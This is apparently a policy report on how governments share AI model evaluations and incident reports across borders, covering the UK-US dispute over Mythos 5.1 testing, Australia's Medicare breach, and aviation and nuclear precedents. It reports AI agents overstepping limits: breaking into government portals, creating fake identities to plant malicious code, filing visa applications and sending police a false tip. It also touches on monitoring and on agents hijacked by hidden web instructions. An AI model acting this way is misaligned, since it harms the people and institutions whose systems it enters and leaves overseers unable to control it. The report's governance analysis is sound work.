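Britain has no comparable power. Its institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but it relied on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the summer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out a law. A letter on the UK Parliament website asks the government whether voluntary commitments are still enough after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

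A British law requiring developers to hand over models for testing would help only if the developers were free to obey it. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5 at the time, the company could not have complied with both governments. This would have left a regulatory gap, because Britain could have kept the model off its market but could not have tested it.

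### The dispute of September and October 2026

Until then, British testers had enjoyed unusually good access. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it did not release to the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before deployment.

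Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the British institute had not received the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Some people wondered whether this was connected to the institute's July tests, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code into a real software project. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to those findings.

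On 24 September, Politico reported a different explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the companies' launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped the institute from testing Mythos in April, perhaps because American testers had gone first.

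Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Narayan meanwhile lobbied behind the scenes. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision.

The evidence for these events varies a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
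| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch | Its director acknowledged the lack of access, and Anthropic said it had limited the model to American organisations |
| The White House asked the companies to hold models back | Politico cited a senior US official and another person, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Politico said the company appeared to have agreed. Anthropic declined to comment |
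| OpenAI withheld its GPT-6 models from the institute | Unclear. OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph reported it. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters |

Accounts also differ on how forceful the White House was. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request. Companies can refuse a request, but those that depend on the government for contracts and export permission may not feel free to.

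### Has access resumed?

Britain has probably regained access in some form, but there seems to be no official confirmation. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reinstated access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), is more cautious. It says that developers can now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, which doesn't show that any of them have done so.

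Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it probably understates the interruption. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

The British government is unlikely to clear this up. In January a member of Parliament asked which companies had provided their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good commercial reasons for this policy, but a foreign regulator deciding whether to rely on the institute can't tell from public information which models it has examined, or whether it did so before release.

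### The American framework under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An unnamed White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

A small group of national security officials develops classified tests and sets a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early, presumably so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

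The public can read the order but not the threshold, and the government has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside this process can catch errors. Liu proposes giving the job of checking to federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while the tests could stay classified.

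A foreign regulator can verify very little of this. It can ask developers whether they took part, but it can't repeat the tests or see how close a model came to the threshold. Without help from the developer or the US government, it can't distinguish a model that fell below the threshold from one that nobody submitted. Even the full results would cover only hacking, so the EU could not use them to judge whether a model helps people make pathogens or manipulates users on a large scale.

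The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing centre, is also reportedly limited in what it may publish. A search in early December 2026 found no original document behind these reports, so they are not good evidence of how much the centre is holding back.

### Why sharing gets harder as models improve

When a model can do little harm, its home government loses almost nothing by letting foreigners test it, and foreigners have little need to. As models become more dangerous, other countries need better evidence about them, but the home government has more reason to restrict access. Anthropic's models seem to fit this pattern, with joint testing in 2024 and the withholding of Mythos 5.1 less than two years later. This is only one company, however, and the Trump administration's dislike of binding safety rules may explain some of the change.

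The United States has a fairly strong case for testing models first. A model that finds flaws in software will find them in American power stations and government networks, and early access gives their operators time to fix them. Every extra tester also creates another route by which the model or its credentials might leak, adding to a risk that is already high. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, has said that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

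American officials could also point to the AI Security Institute's own record. Across 122 test runs in July, its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Some of these affected real people and systems outside the test, though the institute found no resulting harm. It has since worked on its security, monitoring and isolation of test environments, as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains. American companies had similar accidents in the same period, so this is an argument for secure testing everywhere, not just for keeping models in the United States.

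But these arguments justify a head start more than an exclusion. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, with the same flaws. By September, Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. A government institute using the model through a controlled interface seems unlikely to be a much greater security risk than all of them.

The host state also has reasons to want its own review. Its citizens will bear some of the harm if the model is dangerous, and they can't vote out the foreign officials who tested it. The home government may want its companies to succeed abroad, and the executive order pairs security with promoting American innovation. A second team may also notice something the first missed. In November, Burnham listed checks by independent experts among four guardrails on which he wanted international agreement (Prime Minister's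 Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

A host can act on a finding of danger even if the test records are secret, but it needs to see the records before it accepts that a model lacks a skill. A classified testing system is therefore of limited use for mutual recognition, which mostly depends on reassurances of this second kind.

Much of the dispute could be about timing. Suppose American testers receive a model on day 1, its first outside users get it on day 31, and British testers need three weeks. If the British must wait until the Americans finish, they start on day 31 and report on day 51, when outside users have had the model for almost three weeks. If they start on day 10, they finish before outside users get it, and the Americans still have a nine-day head start. Nine days may be too short to repair a power grid's software, but 30 days is also too short, so both governments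 would have to settle for finding the worst problems.

### Four ways to share without giving everything away

Governments have several options between handing over a model and sharing nothing.

| Arrangement | What the host learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | The results and how both teams got them | Both teams need access at the same time |
| Staff exchange | How careful the other institute is | Secrecy rules may stop visitors from reporting what they saw |
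| Secure access on the developer's premises | Its own results, possibly with white-box access | The developer may be able to watch the tests, and its government can still refuse entry |
| Shared summaries | The other side's conclusions | The host has to take them largely on trust |

Joint testing gives a host the best evidence, and the American and British institutes showed they could do it when they tested Claude and o1 in 2024. But those models were far less capable than today's, so the security objections were weaker.

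Testing on the developer's premises addresses the fear of theft. The visiting team could examine the weights on the company's own computers and leave with only its notes, after a security check. Its access could expire when the test ends. The team would need some way to keep its test questions from the developer. But this arrangement would not have settled the September dispute, because the team can't get in if the computers are in California and the US government objects.

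Staff exchanges and summaries are easier to arrange because neither requires the developer to admit a second team. They work best together, since a Canadian official who has spent six months with the London institute is much better placed to judge its two-page summaries than one who has never seen its work.

### What Britain and Canada agreed

The UK-Canada partnership shows how much two close allies were willing to agree on. The two governments announced it on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph's report, as a renewal of an arrangement from May 2024. The Cabinet Office says it covers three areas.

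The two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. This wording is unusually direct, but it covers security practices, not evaluation results. The governments will also share sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. These channels might also carry test records that are too dangerous to publish. The governments will hold regular exchanges about new capabilities and testing methods.

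They committed less firmly to the arrangements that would produce the best evidence. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not mention access on developers' premises. Canada can therefore expect to hear more about British findings, but it has no promise that it can take part in the tests.

The larger limitation is that neither country controls access to the American models. If the British institute is denied access, Canada loses its evaluations too. A Canadian regulator relying entirely on the institute would have had no British evaluation of Mythos 5.1 when the model launched. The AI Security Institute also announced closer cooperation with Australia in May and Germany in June, so one decision in Washington could leave several governments without evidence. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, but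 it can test new American models for them only if it has access.

Canada could reduce this dependence by making its own agreements with developers, though the White House could ask companies to ignore those too. A firmer solution would need a commitment from the United States, such as a promise to give partners a fixed number of days with each new model before release, with agreed access levels and security rules, while keeping a short head start for itself. In return, partners could agree not to repeat tests whose records they had seen. If the United States withheld a model, partners would not have to recognise its review of that model. Britain and Canada have little leverage to get this alone, since refusing a leading model would hurt their own users. They would have more if they negotiated alongside the EU, which can already demand access by law and could keep a model off a much larger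 market.

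## How serious incidents are reported across borders

Testing models before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly when a model does harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and no law at the time seems to have required it to tell Australia at all.

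### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

The agent was running inside OpenAI, without a public model's usual safeguards, on a task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November, to reconstruct what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian and others, adds the last contact in the table.

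| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
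| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator find out |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 days to tell Australia. The news then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

OpenAI noticed the breach only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. According to the same post, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met him in early September and did not mention the breach.

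The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its own response. It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

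### Which duties would have reached Australia

Australia's own reporting rules did not fit the case. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a requirement that businesses that pay a ransom after a cyber incident report the payment within 72 hours. Rules of this kind are written for companies that are victims, but OpenAI was the intruder, and nobody had demanded a ransom.

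California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's definition has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
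- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach injured nobody, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so it probably met none of these.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the Californian deadline shortens to 24 hours and the developer must instead report to whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, such as a police force with jurisdiction. This is the only part of the statute that might lead a developer to warn a foreign authority, because the appropriate authority for a danger to patients in Sydney would presumably be Australian.

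New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the shorter deadline would apply to much the same narrow set of events.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed number of days. The Medicare breach probably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

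The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The Code counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closest of these texts to covering what the agent did. But it is doubtful whether the Code applied to an internal model, and the report would have gone to Brussels.

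The United States had no federal reporting rule until 9 October, when the White House's SI Force announced one. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Anthropic had just disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which says companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The statement calls this "not optional" but cites no statute, mentions no penalty and does not define an incident. The SI Force told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public", which could include a foreign agency, but its general requirement does not specify who should receive disclosures.

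| Duty | Who gets the report | Deadline | Would it have sent a report to Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 cyber security legislation | The Australian government | 72 hours after a ransom payment | No, because nobody paid a ransom |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours | No. Nobody was hurt or in imminent danger |
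| New York, RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | No. It was not yet in force, and the breach probably would not have counted |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The same | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No. At most, Brussels would have heard by 17 August |
| SI Force demand | Not stated. Anthropic had to tell those affected and the public | Immediately | Perhaps, but it came a month after OpenAI's email |

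Australian authorities would not necessarily have learned of a worse incident any sooner. Suppose the agent had disabled a hospital system in Sydney and a patient had died before OpenAI discovered what had happened. If the model counted as a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California within 15 days. The statute lets Californian officials pass such a report to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. The European Commission may share confidential reports with a foreign regulator, but only under a confidentiality arrangement, and it is not obliged to do so.

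A host country that recognises a foreign review should still require developers to report serious incidents to it directly. Otherwise, the host may never learn that it was wrong to rely on the home regulator. Sending the host a copy of a short notice takes a developer much less work than repeating an evaluation.

### What Australia did next

The Australian government set up a taskforce and asked its agencies for a quick review. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "were inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures work well for malicious hacking but were not designed for this kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. One recommendation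 was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Legislation should follow in 2027.

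A host country can pass such a law without anyone else's agreement, and OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to obey it. The law would work less well against a company with no Australian customers or staff, whose agents can reach Australian computers just as easily. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would also have shortened the delay only in part. Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach.

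### From detection to publication

In mid-October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. The guidance covers most of what a working incident reporting system needs inside a company, but reporting across borders would require some additions.

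Legal deadlines do little to speed up detection because they usually run from discovery. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so here too most of the delay came before the company knew. The agencies advise developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, which might have exposed the Medicare breach in June. They also want companies to give outsiders a way to report a misbehaving agent.

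The company then has to classify the event. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent compromises the limits or safeguards its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt and the effects stay inside the company. The Medicare breach fits this definition far better than it fits California's. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

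For reports between countries, though, the definition is too narrow because it excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. That distinction matters to an engineer looking for the cause, but Services Australia would have had the same hole in its server whether or not the agent had been hijacked. An international rule should cover both cases and let the company establish the cause later.

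Governments also need a common severity scale, or they will receive either too few notices or too many to read. The agencies tell each developer to set its own criteria, and they leave severity scores for future work.

Next, the company notifies its home regulator. An American developer might soon have to report to offices in several states and to the SI Force, which has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a federal process. A single form that all of them accept would save the company time when it is busiest.

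The company should warn affected states at the same time as its home regulator. If Australia had to wait for Washington to forward the news, any official in between could delay it. The first notice can be a few sentences long, giving the time of the incident, the system involved, what the agent did and whether it has stopped. It should go to an office that is staffed at all hours, which would have saved Australia at least the first 36 hours.

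To correct the problem, the victim fixes the vulnerability, and the developer finds out why its controls failed and checks them before letting its agents run again. The guidance tells developers to collect and keep evidence of what the agents did to support this work. Services Australia needed that evidence too, since it spent several days confirming a vulnerability that OpenAI had already found and offered to explain.

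The report is published last, after the victim has fixed the problem, so that it does not help other attackers. Other governments and developers can then look for the same weakness in their own systems. California will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, which may show trends but will be too late and too general to help them do this.

### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments have a treaty for a similar problem, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it came into force a month later.

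The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that are or may be physically affected. It must give the time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident, then promptly send any information that would help limit the damage. Every member must name a contact point that is always available.

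The convention leaves much to the state where the accident happened. It does not say how much radiation is significant for safety or how many hours "forthwith" allows. The state decides whether a release is likely to cross a border, and a government that wants to stay silent can usually find some reason for doubt. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks are stricter about time. Governments must report an event within 24 hours of assessing it as a possible international emergency.

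Three features of the convention would suit AI well. It covers accidents caused by companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as by the state itself. It applies when harm is likely, so nobody has to wait for casualties before reporting. It also requires a permanent contact point, which is cheap to maintain and would have prevented the most avoidable part of the Australian delay.

But the convention works partly because radiation is hard to hide. A government that stays silent knows that its neighbours' instruments may expose it, as Sweden's did. An AI agent may leave no trace that a foreign government would notice. Services Australia went almost three months without discovering the breach, and the American government could not have warned it of something OpenAI had not reported. An AI convention would therefore need to require each member state to oblige companies by law to report incidents,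 as well as requiring governments to notify each other. Signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026 promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but they have set no deadline for doing so.

### Has prevention crowded out response?

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments have concentrated on preventing accidents and neglected how they would respond together after one. Developers' safety policies specify when a company will stop or restrict a model, but include very little about whom it will contact if the model escapes anyway, or what cloud providers, power companies and ministries would do next. These organisations might not discuss their response until a crisis is under way.

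Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that pays for drills, spare staff and disclosure bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread over everyone a disaster might have harmed. Companies also prefer vague plans because a published trigger limits their freedom later. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments that imitate climate negotiations, players who would all gain from preventing a disaster stop contributing when they don't know where the danger point lies.

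The proposed remedy is a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each, at what point and with what resources. The authority in charge would look for gaps and contradictions, then test the plans in drills. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing, and it could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the trigger in its own plan was met.

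The Medicare case supports much of this. If OpenAI had filed a plan for the scenario "an agent enters a foreign government's system", and the plan had been to finish its investigation first and then email a public inbox, Australia could have objected before June. The scale of AI development also supports it, because a safeguard that failed only once in a hundred million runs would still fail about ten times in a billion, and OpenAI had billions of runs to review.

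It is less clear that money spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to response. Mengesha shows that response gets much less attention, but this could equally be because nobody has an incentive to pay for it. Mengesha still thinks that prevention deserves priority for the very worst risks. Prevention and response also overlap, since monitoring that reveals an intrusion within minutes lets a company stop the agent and means the time limit for reporting starts months earlier.

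A register might also fill with plans that nobody intends to follow. Bonds would help, but only if a government were willing to collect them from companies it also wants to attract. Drills with foreign agencies are probably a better start, because they quickly show whether those agencies respond.

### Do reports give too much away?

Readers of a notice about a security hole learn how to exploit it. OpenAI's email described how the server had been made to carry out the agent's instructions, and anyone who read it before Services Australia fixed the fault could have tried the same thing. Security researchers have long dealt with this risk by telling the owner privately and publishing after the repair. The risk is a good reason to delay publication, but not for the developer to delay telling the victim.

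Legal exposure is harder to deal with. As Hoefer points out, a candid report records what failed and when the company knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. A company that expects a lawsuit may investigate slowly, or have lawyers write a report with little information in it. To encourage openness, Australia's 2024 legislation restricts how officials may share what a company tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The government is now also considering criminal liability for AI developers, which could conflict with that aim. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them gather other evidence, and to punish late reporting more heavily than honest reporting of a mistake.

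Companies and their home governments also worry about commercial and military secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. The nuclear convention lets a state supply information in confidence. But a first notice about the Medicare breach would not have needed to describe how OpenAI trained the model or what else the model could do.

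The argument for secrecy is strongest when the model is classified or unannounced, because even a short notice reveals that it exists and what it can break into. The home government may then want to withhold the notice, and no one else could judge whether its reasons were good. An agreement could let it withhold the model's name and methods for a fixed period but still require it to disclose that an agent had entered another country's system.

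## How recognition is kept valid when a model changes

Suppose Canada accepts a British finding that a model can't break into a well-defended network without expert help. The finding applies to the version the London institute tested, with the tools and computing budget the model had at the time. Any of these may have changed by the time a hospital in Toronto uses the model. Canada won't learn of such a change from incident reports, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

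The developer may train the model further or relax its safeguards. Customers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), connect it to software that lets it search the web and run programs, or pay for more computation so that the model can produce longer reasoning or make more attempts. New tools and extra computation do not change the model's weights, so a regulator that identifies a model by its weights would not detect them.

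A certificate could cover only the configuration that the evaluators tested, but then it would lapse as soon as a customer added a tool. Alternatively, the evaluators could fine-tune the model themselves, give it the best tools and the largest budget available, and still require a safety margin. That certificate would last longer, but the evaluators would be guessing about tools that nobody has written yet, so someone would eventually have to evaluate the model again.

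### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have long experience of products that change after approval, and the 737 MAX is their worst recent failure. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design. Authorities elsewhere issue their own approvals, but they check only part of the design and rely on the home authority for the rest. An agreement between the EU and the United States has governed this process since May 2011. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, then head of the EU's aviation agency, EASA, said that under the agreement EASA had become less and less involved in projects that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved.

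The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show that the parts it had changed, and the parts those changes affected, met the applicable requirements, but it did not have to show compliance again for the rest. Some of the design rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967.

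One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds. The official inquiry, Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), brought together the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. In a letter, its chairman describes how MCAS went from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system", and asks whether poor communication explains why nobody dealt with the consequences. Bellamy (2019) reports from the same inquiry that Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel" and that they added the low-speed values during flight testing. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS to the FAA as one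 complete function.

The safety issues that FAA (2022) later listed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to repeat its command after resetting, and how far it could move the tail. The inquiry nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, or with how systems and pilots interact. The chairman's letter concluded that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

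On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the tail began to move by itself. Foreign authorities mostly relied on that change and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

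China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, while the FAA was still telling other authorities that it was airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was among the last to ground it, acting a few hours after Canada on 13 March. The earlier authorities acted before investigators had established a cause, because two new aircraft had crashed in similar circumstances. The FAA waited for tracking data that linked the two flights more directly. That was a defensible reason to wait, but the FAA also had more to admit, because a grounding implied that both its certification and its correction after the first crash had been inadequate.

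EASA then did much of the work that it had previously left to the Americans. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months (EASA 2020). Investigators had identified MCAS and related alerts as the main cause, but EASA reviewed the entire flight control system, according to Wings Magazine. It also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. Before lifting the ban, it required a sufficient understanding of both accidents, mandatory design changes that it had approved itself, and adequate pilot training. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Ky said that EASA would judge American aircraft more independently in future.

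### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI developers release products in families and will want to compare each update with the one before, but small changes can then add up without a new evaluation. Suppose an agreement requires a new evaluation whenever an update raises a model's pass rate on a set of hacking tasks by more than five percentage points. Five updates of four points each would take the model from 30% to 50% without triggering one. Comparing every update with the last evaluated version would prevent this, and in this example the second update would require a new evaluation.

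The MAX also shows why a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change is important. Boeing's engineers may well have sincerely believed that MCAS was nothing new, since an earlier aircraft had used something similar. An AI company might think the same about a web browser it had already given to another model, even though combining that browser with a model much better at hacking would be new.

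EASA could review the Boeing 737 MAX only because it still employed people with the skills to do so. A small AI regulator might no longer have such people after years of relying on the UK.

Other features of the aircraft case apply poorly to AI. Everyone knew within hours that an aircraft had crashed, but Australia took almost three months to learn that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal. Attackers also search for ways around a model's safeguards, which passengers don't do with aircraft, so a finding can become outdated even if the model and its tools stay the same.

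A developer can switch off a model on its own servers for every customer within minutes, which is faster than any aviation authority can ground a fleet. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so nearly all the protection has to come from the evaluation before release, and the evaluators should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

### Why a yearly review is too slow

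*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The right-hand column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, because in January METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

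| Interval | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 20 months (EASA's review of the MAX) | 47 times | 7 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

At the current rate, time horizons rise about tenfold between yearly reviews and about a hundredfold between reviews two years apart. The estimate of the rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would put the yearly rise between eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was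 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is also not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship is more regular outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes. The best public models passed that range some time ago, and their time horizons now reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the objection applies more to the early growth than to the table.

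A more serious limitation is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models do worse on messier work, and that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

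Time horizons don't measure risk directly either. A model with ten times the horizon isn't ten times as dangerous. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and laboratory skill that no software task measures, and better safeguards may offset some of a model's added ability. Risk can also rise faster than the horizon. If a model fails at only one of an attack's dozen steps, a small improvement at that step could make the whole attack possible.

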